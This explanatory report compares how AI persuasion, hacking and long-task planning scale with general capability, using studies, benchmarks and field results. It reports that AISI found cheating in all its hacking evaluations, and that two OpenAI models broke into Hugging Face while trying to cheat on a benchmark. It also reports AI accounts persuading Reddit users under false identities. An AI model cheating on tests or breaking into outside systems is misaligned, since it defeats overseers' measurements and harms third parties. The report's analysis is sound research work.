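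The researchers called these sharply diminishing returns, because each further gain of the same size takes ten times as many parameters. Hardy and colleagues also expressed the general factor's rise with size as a fixed gain per tenfold increase, so the diminishing returns do not mean that persuasion lags behind general capability.

To find the reason, Hackenburg and colleagues scored the messages out of 3 on whether they were legible, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. Models that averaged 2 or less persuaded nobody. When the researchers adjusted for this score, the effect of model size shrank towards zero and was no longer statistically significant. Message length, readability and emotional or moral language did not reliably predict persuasion. The largest models already had perfect scores, so the researchers expected little benefit from making models even larger.

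The published version, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025), is more cautious and calls task completion only a "potential mediator", meaning a step through which size may affect persuasion. Adjusting for such a step does not show that size is irrelevant. The result suggests that capability matters at least until a model can reliably write a coherent argument for its assigned side, which some small models of 2024 could not do. The task completion score stops at 3, so an adequate argument and an excellent one can get the same score.

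### Compute, post-training and prompts

Conversations persuade people more than single messages do. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 707 British political issues. It reports 76,977 participants, but *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) puts the number of people at more than 42,000, so the larger figure probably counts many people more than once. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A 200-word message from GPT-4o moved readers by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it moved people about three points more. After a month, 36 to 42 percent of the conversation's effect remained.

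To separate the effect of scale from that of post-training, the researchers gave a set of open models the same post-training in ordinary conversation. They compared these with models that companies had post-trained in their own, mostly undisclosed ways. They measured scale by the computing power used for a model's initial training.

| Models | Gain in points per tenfold increase in compute | 95% interval |
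|---|---|---|
| All | 1.59 | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Uniformly trained | 1.83 | 1.42 to 2.25 |
| Developer-trained | 0.32 | −1.18 to 1.85 |

The interval in the last row includes both zero and the slope for uniformly trained models, so the result does not show that scale has stopped mattering for commercial models. The slope is harder to measure for developer-trained models because their compute varied by a factor of about 360, compared with about 5,000 for the uniformly trained models.

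Two versions of GPT-4o provide better evidence that something other than scale matters. They used about the same compute, but the version from March 2025 was 3.5 points more persuasive than the one from August 2024. At 1.59 points per tenfold increase in compute, a gain that large would take about 160 times as much. The newer version was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which are probably much larger.

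However, general capability depends on more than compute. OpenAI's later post-training may also have improved GPT-4o on ordinary benchmarks, in which case the 3.5 points would partly reflect a more capable model. To settle this, researchers would have to compare models' persuasiveness with their scores on a general measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models directly for persuasion. They built a reward model by fine-tuning a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change a person's mind. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model picked the one with the highest predicted effect. For one small and one large Llama model, choosing replies this way added 2.3 points to an average effect of 7.3. Training the same models to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier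 conversations added only 0.3 points, which could be chance.

Hackenburg and colleagues reported in their preprint that the persuasive effect of the small model, Llama 3.1 8B, rose from about 6 points to about 9 with a version of GPT-4o choosing its replies. That put it level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which took about 50 times as much compute to train. A model with modest general capability can therefore be part of a very persuasive system. Choosing replies this way added only about 0.6 points for commercial models, perhaps because their candidate replies varied less.

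### The volume of information

Prompts also made a difference. An instruction to use facts and evidence produced an average effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques from human campaigning did worse than the simple instruction: moral reframing (arguing from the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (listening at length and exchanging personal stories). Tailoring arguments to the individual added only 0.4 points.

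The researchers suspected that the information prompt worked because it made models say more. They counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation and found that, across prompts, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims explained 44 percent of the variability in persuasive effects across all the conditions they tested.

When models made more claims, those claims were often less accurate. With the information prompt, 62 percent of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent with other prompts. The inaccuracy itself did not seem to persuade people, since telling a Llama model to invent information did not make it more persuasive.

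The researchers estimate that the best combination of model, prompt, personalisation and training would produce an effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 1.59 points, compute alone would have to increase more than 10,000-fold to produce the same gain.

### Whether general capability drove recent gains

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) attribute more of models' persuasiveness to general capability in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. They ran two American survey experiments with 19,145 participants in total. Seven models argued about raising the minimum wage and about letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees charged to state residents. The experiments measured the change in the percentage of people who took the model's side, so the figures are not comparable with points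 on an agreement scale.

In August 2025, conversations with four models raised support for the immigration policy by an average of 20.3 percentage points, while a campaign video raised it by 13.5. The conversations lasted seven turns, though, and took far longer than a video of 30 to 60 seconds. An earlier study in a similar setting, using Claude 3.5, found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion. Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general capability have made models substantially more persuasive. But the new experiments did not include Claude 3.5, so differences between the studies could explain part of the change.

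The ranking of developers does not fit the conclusion well. Grok 4 came last in the second experiment, in November 2025, and last or second to last on each issue in the first. Yet Chen and colleagues cite its score of 50.7 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, about twice that of OpenAI's o3, as a sign of how fast general capability was rising.

The ranking also depends on the prompt. These are the effects in the November experiment, in percentage points:

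| Model | Simple instruction | Information prompt | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 | 18.7 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 | 14.7 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 | 11.8 |

GPT-5 was the most persuasive model with the simple instruction and the least persuasive with the information prompt. GPT-4.1 had also done worse with that prompt in August. The margins of error are wide, about 5 to 11 points, partly because effects varied by issue and side. Still, changing the prompt moved GPT-5's result by 9.4 points, more than the 6.9-point gap between the best and worst models overall.

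Comparing successive releases gives Chen and colleagues' conclusion more support. Grok 4 was in both experiments, so the table shows each other model's lead over it in percentage points.

| Developer's older and newer model | Immigration: older | Immigration: newer | Minimum wage: older | Minimum wage: newer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, then 4.5 | 3.6 | 7.3 | 3.2 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4.1, then GPT-5 | 0.2 | 3.8 | −1.0 | 3.8 |
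| Gemini 2.5 Flash, then Gemini 3 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 1.4 | 2.9 |

All six leads grew, as we would expect if general improvements raise persuasion within a model line, but the evidence is weak. On the minimum wage, each increase has a margin of error of about five points, and if Grok 4 did poorly by chance in November, that would inflate all the increases. In the second experiment, unlike the first, the models always argued against the participant's own view. Even if the gains are real, the newer models had different post-training as well as greater general capability, so either could explain them.

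Chen and colleagues analysed 4,790 conversations and found that people changed their minds more when the model urged some action, such as calling a state representative. The use of named sources and figures was not clearly associated with larger changes. These are only correlations, and a model may be more likely to suggest action to someone who is already being persuaded. The earlier result on information relied on a count of claims rather than a rating for named sources, so the two results conflict less than they first appear to.

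### AI against expert persuaders

Competing against skilled human persuaders is a stronger test of persuasive ability. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. The first three measured changes in attitude. Participants were not told whether they were talking to a person or to one of six commercial models. The models had only a prompt and no special training in persuasion.

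| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect in points | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row compares the debaters with AI in the same experiment, while the others use AI's average over three experiments.

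All the human persuaders except the randomly chosen laypeople competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues by vote and spent about eight paid hours on research. For the coaching, 43 of them returned for another eight hours with a tool that showed how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the listener's opinion and what the AI would have said instead. They improved by 1.0 point, which could be chance. The highest estimate for any individual human was 9.9 points, four points below the AI's average in those experiments.

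Debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken 95 seconds, while the AI had written 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to an average of 55 words and 92 seconds, its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.6.

This tie is strong evidence that AI's lead over the experts depends on how much it can write in the time available. AI still persuades well without that advantage. When it wrote as slowly and briefly as the debaters, it matched people who had prepared for about 16 hours, and its effect was roughly twice that of the randomly chosen laypeople.

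Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the advantage to the number of claims. The limits cut AI's claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the logarithm of the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variance in average effects. But the number of claims can't be the whole explanation, because the coached debaters tied with an AI that made 12 claims per conversation. Judging from the reported increases, the debaters made only about five. They evidently got more out of each claim or persuaded people in other ways.

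The mechanism also weakens the link between persuasiveness and general capability. A more capable model may find more relevant facts, but part of the advantage comes from speed, and even a fairly weak language model can produce 300 words in seconds.

Listeners were poor judges of the claims' accuracy. The share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with the listener's sense that the other side had lied or made things up. True and false claims were also about equally associated with persuasion.

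### Donations and lasting effects

People can change a survey answer without giving anything up, so the fourth experiment measured donations. Participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. They then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with a control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence.

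The result shows that AI's advantage extends beyond stated opinions to donations, though only of very small sums. The canvassers also had to work in text, without the voice and presence they may usually rely on. A model that excels at changing attitudes will not necessarily excel at changing behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which the two effects were uncorrelated and conversations full of information were less effective at prompting political action. They therefore told Claude to describe what a donation achieves, an approach that had worked better for prompting action.

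The researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026. Among 2,782 people from the first three experiments, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the humans' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which left AI 1.5 points ahead. When people received another £1 to divide, the effect on donations was no longer distinguishable from zero.

### From the laboratory to the world

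Researchers paid the participants in these experiments to hold the conversations. Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, argues that persuading people is easier than getting their attention. The conversation itself costs almost nothing, but he cites an estimate that, once the cost of reaching people is included, persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 with traditional campaign methods.

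Scarce attention reduces the value of persuasive skill but does not eliminate it, because a campaign's average effect is the effect of each conversation multiplied by the share of people who have one. Suppose a campaign approaches a million people, and 1 percent of them have a conversation that moves them by 13 points. Average opinion shifts by 0.13 points, or by about 0.02 points after some months if the effect fades as it did in the follow-up. Doubling the model's persuasiveness would double both figures, but so would getting another 1 percent to talk.

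People's existing views also limit the effect. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes a study of the 2024 US presidential election in which a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points in about six minutes. Most models moved people a good deal more on single issues, although the two kinds of study may not be directly comparable.

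In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research group Forethought, Linch (2026) places AI somewhere between the median human and the median professional at persuasion, defined broadly to include deception, building relationships and shaping what large groups believe. Linch accepts that AI beats professionals in the laboratory but gives more weight to how little influence it seems to have elsewhere. This apparent lack of influence is also weak evidence, because successful covert persuasion would be hard to notice.

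Linch also describes the best evidence that laboratory tests *understate* the skill. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their views. The accounts did better than about 98 percent of human users. OpenAI's own test, in which contractors rated written arguments, had put the model at about the 78th percentile. Some of the Reddit accounts used false identities, including that of a trauma counsellor, which most laboratories would not allow. However, the two tests used different measures, and visitors to the forum are already paying attention and have said they are open to persuasion.

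The best answer to Simon is that some AI systems already have an audience. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, including about politics. A chatbot's developer, or anyone who gains control of the chatbot, can reach these people without having to find listeners as a campaign does. People may also return many times, and nobody knows whether repeated conversations would keep the persuasive effect from fading.

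*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* also argues that a powerful AI system could target a person's allies and social media as well as the person, who might be unable to avoid the system. This is a serious possibility for a system that already has such reach. The argument explains less about how a system would gain that reach, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that platforms may respond to more capable AI with stricter identity checks.

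### How far persuasion follows general capability

General capability predicts persuasiveness fairly well across a wide range of models, but poorly among the leading ones. When models were given the same post-training, those trained on more compute were clearly more persuasive. Among commercial models the link is uncertain, and changing the prompt moved GPT-5 from first place to last. If a new model is better at mathematics than its predecessor, an evaluator should expect it to be at least somewhat more persuasive, but still needs to test it on people, with more than one prompt.

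Persuasiveness also rises slowly with compute. At 1.59 points per tenfold increase, a model trained with 100 times the compute of the leading models of early 2025 would gain about three points, less than OpenAI gained between two versions of GPT-4o. Writing more in each conversation will also eventually stop helping. AI already wrote about 1,900 words in a typical conversation with the debaters' audiences, which takes roughly eight minutes to read. Reading twice as many would take longer than the median conversation, which lasted 14 minutes. A slow rise can still matter in a close election, and nobody has measured how quickly persuasion over weeks or by voice would improve with compute.

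Whether general capability is enough depends on the task. A commercial model with a well-chosen prompt beat elite debaters at changing a stranger's opinion in a text conversation, without any training specifically for persuasion. However, developers had already post-trained these models to give answers that people like, so the result does not isolate the effect of general capability. Influence in the world also requires other things, above all an audience and a way to hold its attention, which a higher benchmark score does not provide.

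## Hacking: tests and field results

A program can score most hacking tests by checking whether the attack worked, whereas measuring persuasion takes human listeners. Hacking is also close to work that language models do every day, since an attacker reads unfamiliar code, writes and runs programs, and uses the errors to decide what to change. Programming and agent tasks make up nearly a third of the benchmarks behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so hacking should load highly on a general factor estimated from those benchmarks.

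How highly depends on how closely hacking resembles coding. A moderate correlation with a coding benchmark would guarantee nothing. But if a hacking test correlated at 0.9 with a coding benchmark whose loading is 0.84, its correlation with the factor could not be lower than

0.9 × 0.84 − √((1 − 0.9²) × (1 − 0.84²)) = 0.52.

The 0.9 is only an illustration. *Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking ability, mentions the argument that coding and hacking skills correlate highly and that coding tests therefore help a great deal in evaluating hacking.

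Ren and colleagues found that models' written knowledge useful for cyberattacks closely tracks their general capability. However, *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) combined written questions with attack and defence exercises, and showed that knowledge of security does not imply skill at attack or defence.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes finding a vulnerability, which is a software mistake an attacker could use, from exploiting it to do something useful to the attacker, such as running commands on the victim's machine. An attack on an organisation takes both skills, and usually also a long series of moves from one computer to the next. Researchers test the ability to make these moves on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with weaknesses built in.

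Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's restricted model of April 2026, improved very unevenly on these skills. The table compares it with Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier.

| Test | Task | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | crash a program through a known flaw | 74% | 83% |
| ExploitGym | take control through a known flaw (898 flaws) | 15 | 157 |
| ExploitBench | the same, in a browser component (41 flaws) | 0 | 21 |
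| Firefox test | the same, in one browser | 2 successes | 181 successes |
| The Last Ones | 32-step attack on a simulated company network | 16 steps | 22 steps |

The CyberGym result for Mythos Preview comes from Anthropic's system card, which gives Opus 4.6 67 percent. Epoch AI uses a later, corrected figure of 74 percent for Opus 4.6. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, report the ExploitGym and ExploitBench results in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, though university researchers led the development of both tests.

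Between the two models, the odds of success (successes divided by failures) rose about twelvefold on ExploitGym and 1.7-fold on CyberGym. Part of the difference may come from the tests, since Epoch AI suspects that the best models have nearly reached the maximum score on CyberGym. However, Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern within ExploitBench, where every model they tested could trigger the flaws but only Mythos Preview could reliably get past the browser's inner defences.

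The best comparison uses one test for both skills. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran each model once on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash it caused. Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes of the two mildest kinds, and Mythos Preview caused 595, a little more than twice as many. Mythos Preview also took full control of a program ten times, which Opus 4.6 never did.

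The 181 Firefox successes are mostly repeats, because almost every successful run used the same two flaws, whichever flaw the model had started from. When Anthropic removed those two flaws, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. Across both versions of the test, it used four flaws, while Opus 4.6 used one unreliably.

Successful exploits may go from rare to routine even if the underlying skill improves smoothly, because a long attack has many steps that can fail. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and any failure ends it. A model that succeeds at each step 95 percent of the time completes the attack 19 percent of the time. At 98 percent per step, it completes the attack 52 percent of the time. General capability could therefore raise hacking success steeply near such a threshold, whereas it seems to raise persuasion by only a few points for each tenfold increase in computing power.

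### Ahead of which trend?

Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into a separate index, the Cyber-ECI, and drew a straight line through the leading models' scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of this line, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, was about three months ahead (1 to 5). Most of the benchmarks measure exploitation, so the result is only weak evidence of how well the models find flaws.

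The version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave to its partners in April was considerably stronger than an early version. According to Epoch AI, some people concluded that GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview were equally good at hacking because they had compared GPT-5.5 with the early version, on benchmarks too easy to distinguish between the best models.

Being seven months ahead of the trend in hacking does not mean being seven months ahead of general capability, because general capability may have jumped too. Epoch AI scales all its subject indexes to rise at the same overall pace as its general index, so they can reveal a sudden jump in one subject but not years of faster improvement.

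Anthropic's system card contains evidence that general capability did jump. The company fitted its own version of the ECI to about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and compared the rate of improvement before and after each of three dates. The later rate was 1.86 to 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on the date. Anthropic warns that few of its benchmarks are hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely and that a different selection could change the result. It also doesn't say how many of the internal benchmarks involve hacking, so the jumps in general capability and hacking may overlap.

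Until early 2026, leading models' time horizons, the lengths of task they can complete, grew about as fast for hacking as for software work in general. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, calculates time horizons for hacking at an 80 percent success rate. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the leading models' time horizon doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024 to February 2026, growing about sixfold a year. An estimate from November 2025 had put the doubling time at eight months. For software work in general, AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's data, which is about sevenfold growth a year.

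Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then rose well above AISI's trend. It is impossible to say how far above, because only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. Adding Mythos Preview to METR's software data shortens the doubling time only slightly, to four months. This hints that hacking improved more than other software skills, but a single new model can't move a fitted trend much in any case.

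### General improvement or targeted training

Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to find and exploit flaws. They attribute these abilities to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, and say the same improvements that make the model better at repairing flaws also make it better at exploiting them. In a passage quoted by Developments Today's *New benchmark results narrow the distance between AI safety narratives*, AISI similarly says the results are probably a by-product of general progress rather than a breakthrough specific to one model. A different developer's model, GPT-5.5, also achieved strong results in the same month, which supports that reading.

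The word "explicitly" leaves room for doubt, though. Training a model to repair software involves reading code for mistakes, reproducing crashes and checking fixes, which are also parts of hacking. In Thomson's terms, the two skills share many elements. A developer could train most of a hacker's skills without ever setting a hacking task, and a correlation between coding and hacking benchmarks would then reflect what developers choose to train as well as general ability. Anthropic says that human research advances produced the general jump, but it has not published what they were, so outsiders cannot check how closely the training resembled security work.

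Developers can also use training to hold down a model's hacking skill while its other skills improve, as Anthropic reportedly did with Claude Opus 4.7. Without that training, the model's hacking score might well have risen along with its software skills.

### Later models and uneven skills

GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model, shows how unevenly the parts of hacking can improve between releases. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the company compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol:

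| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on real, current software and devices | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Long attack scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| Single tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Single tasks: network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Single tasks: evasion | 51% | 52% |

Evasion (avoiding detection) barely changed while everything else improved. It had the most room to improve of the three kinds of single task, so a ceiling can't explain the result, but there were only 22 challenges across the three kinds, and a few unusual ones could be responsible. Neither model solved any of the challenges on real systems that Irregular had rated hardest. Irregular's ratings matched the newer model's results only roughly, and they didn't match those of the older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved 14 percent of the "easy" challenges and 17 percent of the "hard" ones.

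Open-weight models, which anyone can download, show a second split, between short tasks that test one skill at a time and the simulated network The Last Ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two of these models with closed ones. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 on the short tasks, but worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model, on The Last Ones. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on the short tasks, a lag of four months, but only Opus 4.5 on the simulated network, a lag of nearly seven months.

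AISI points out that the models may get stuck on the network because they lack the hacking skill for a particular step, or because they cannot sustain a long plan. If the problem is planning, it would affect agent work in general, and benchmarks of long office or software tasks might reveal it as well as a hacking test would. Mythos Preview's lead over other top models also showed mainly in the long attack. On AISI's apprentice-level tasks, as UC Today noted, it solved over 85 percent, about the same as GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6.

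Skill at defence may follow general capability less closely. SentinelLABS, the research arm of a security company, reviewed benchmarks for defenders in *LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)* and concluded that excelling at coding and mathematics does little to directly improve a model's performance on security tasks. But SentinelLABS also thinks that none of these benchmarks measures what matters to defenders, which weakens its evidence. The Cyber-ECI cannot settle the question either, because only one of its benchmarks focuses explicitly on defence.

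### What compute, tools and access add

A model's hacking score depends partly on its limit on tokens (pieces of text that a model reads or writes). AISI limits its short tasks to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare old and new models. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a task length for them. On the simulated networks, AISI allows 100 million tokens, and recent models were still improving when they reached that limit. Extra tokens help recent models more than older ones, so a low limit makes progress look slower than it is.

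Budget matters even more for finding flaws, because many copies of a model can search at once. If a model has a chance *p* of finding a particular flaw in one run, its chance of finding it at least once in *n* runs is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p*, the chance of success on each run, is one in 1,000, a thousand runs give a 63 percent chance of at least one success. A model with half that chance per run needs two thousand runs for the same odds. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for under $20,000 in total. The runs turned up a 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings. More runs don't help if a model's chance of success is zero, as it nearly was for older models on the hardest exploits.

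Tools made less difference to the Mythos results. Carlini and colleagues used the same simple software around the model as in their earlier searches for flaws, so better tools do not explain Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview took full control on 21 of the 41 flaws with the standard set of tools. The only other system to take full control did so on two, with a proprietary set. Human expertise also seems to matter less than before. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working exploit in the morning.

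Of the things an attacker needs, the tests most often supply access. AISI's simulated networks start the attacker inside, and they have no defenders, no security software and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that an early version of the model completed one of these networks, The Last Ones, in three of ten attempts. The April version completed it in six of ten and was the first model to finish a second network, Cooling Tower, which it did in three of ten. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten. With so few attempts, the difference between three and six could easily be chance, but no model had completed either network before.

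AISI has also found cheating in all its hacking evaluations, so evaluators need to read the records of successful runs before counting those runs as evidence of skill.

### Vulnerabilities found in real software

Field results avoid some of these problems, since nobody planted the flaws and no model can have memorised them from its training data. But the number of flaws found depends on how hard people look. Project Glasswing, for example, through which Anthropic shared Mythos Preview, offered up to $100 million in credits for using the company's models.

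Firefox is the clearest case. Mozilla, which makes the browser, fixed 22 flaws found with Opus 4.6 in one release and 271 found with Mythos Preview in a later one, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. Expert Insights' *Claude Mythos Finds 271 New Firefox Vulnerabilities* points out that the official notice for the later release has only 41 entries in the public register of vulnerabilities, so the 271 may include many minor flaws. Firefox's chief technology officer described the advance as one of cost, because an elite researcher could in principle find the same flaws but would need months of work on each.

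In curl, a widely used and heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the AI tools the project had used before. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. It could equally mean that curl had so few flaws left that even a much better model would have found almost nothing.

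AISLE, a security start-up, reports that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview. Recognising a flaw is easier than finding it among millions of lines of code, but the result suggests that part of the skill is older and cheaper to run than Anthropic's announcement implied. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview's practical advantage in finding flaws is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws matter. This advantage comes partly from its skill at writing exploits, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real.

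The public register shows how much has changed since then. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* counts the flaws that organisations disclose each month:

| Month | High or critical severity | All |
|---|---|---|
| Average for 2025 | 1,634 | 3,983 |
| March 2026 | 2,926 | 5,923 |
| April 2026 | 2,561 | 5,649 |
| July 2026 | 5,421 | 9,756 |
| November 2026 | 7,995 | 17,223 |

Serious disclosures in November were about five times the 2025 average. The timing doesn't link the rise specifically to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7. The April total was slightly below March's, and most of the rise came in the summer and autumn, when several developers had models good at finding flaws. But disclosure lags behind discovery, and Anthropic's partners were using Mythos Preview before the announcement. Serious disclosures among 21 major software organisations rose sooner, and were already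 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April. By July they had reached about 2,500, five times the highest month before the announcement, though Epoch AI notes that greater interest in finding flaws may explain part of this.

AI can find software flaws faster than people fix them. When Anthropic announced the model, software maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 percent of the potential flaws it had found, partly because Anthropic had people check the most serious reports before sending them on. An attacker with a similar model would not have to wait for such checks.

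The field evidence also includes attacks that nobody ordered. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had together broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a hacking benchmark. The models chained at least three previously unknown flaws across the two companies' systems. No tester had supplied a weakened network or a foothold inside Hugging Face, so the attack partly addresses the complaint that the simulated networks are too easy. It doesn't show what GPT-5.6 Sol could have done without the more capable model.

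## Planning, forecasting and research judgement

When open-weight models got stuck on AISI's simulated network, they may have lacked hacking skill or the ability to sustain a long plan. "Planning" covers several skills: finishing a long task, acting well against an opponent, predicting events, and choosing which work is worth doing. The leading models have improved very quickly at long software tasks and have nearly caught up with professional forecasters, but they still do poorly on tests of research judgement.

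### Finishing long tasks

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation calculates time horizons. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded. METR then runs each model six times on every task and fits an S-curve, which can be written as

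chance of success = σ(β × log₂(*h*/*t*)),

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the model's time horizon at 50 percent success, and β shows how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model has a horizon of 10 hours and β is 0.6. It then succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks of about two hours.

Horizons are measured in hours of human work, and models usually finish the same tasks several times faster. A horizon is also an average over very uneven results. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

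By early 2026, METR's tasks were almost too easy to measure the best models. Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was estimated at about 12 hours, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR later warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months, or grow tenfold a year. In January, Cotra had given only a 20 percent chance that the longest horizon would exceed about 40 hours by the end of 2026.

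The estimated growth rate depends on which tasks are tested. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days, which raised the implied growth from tenfold to 17-fold a year.

Errors in the human completion times affect the growth rate less than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis with allowances for these errors, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent each time. But if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow, every horizon could be too long or too short by a factor of up to 2.3. Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 5 to 28 hours.

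Lewis doubted that hours are a unit of capability, and a later analysis partly supports him. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) compared how long 228 tasks take humans with how difficult they were for 26 AI models. Among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for the models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, each doubling of task length added a fairly constant amount of difficulty.

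Finishing long software tasks is the planning skill most clearly linked to general capability, because the ECI, which includes many programming and agent tasks, predicts METR's time horizons well. The link may be weaker for other kinds of long tasks.

### From tidy tasks to real work

METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but the time horizons differed greatly between fields. It expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a program can check. In its follow-up research, models did substantially worse when they were graded on the whole result rather than only the parts a program could check.

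In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do at work. OpenAI and Google have both published success rates for AI on their own research tasks. Naam used ECI scores to estimate the time horizons METR's method would give for the same models at 80 percent success. His estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. For the leading model of September 2026, he estimated 26.7 hours, while the companies' internal horizons come to about 12 and 9 minutes.

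Some of this difference arises because METR's contractors, like the models it tests, start with no knowledge of the project, so they take longer than an employee who knows the code. A job that takes the employee 12 minutes might take a contractor an hour.

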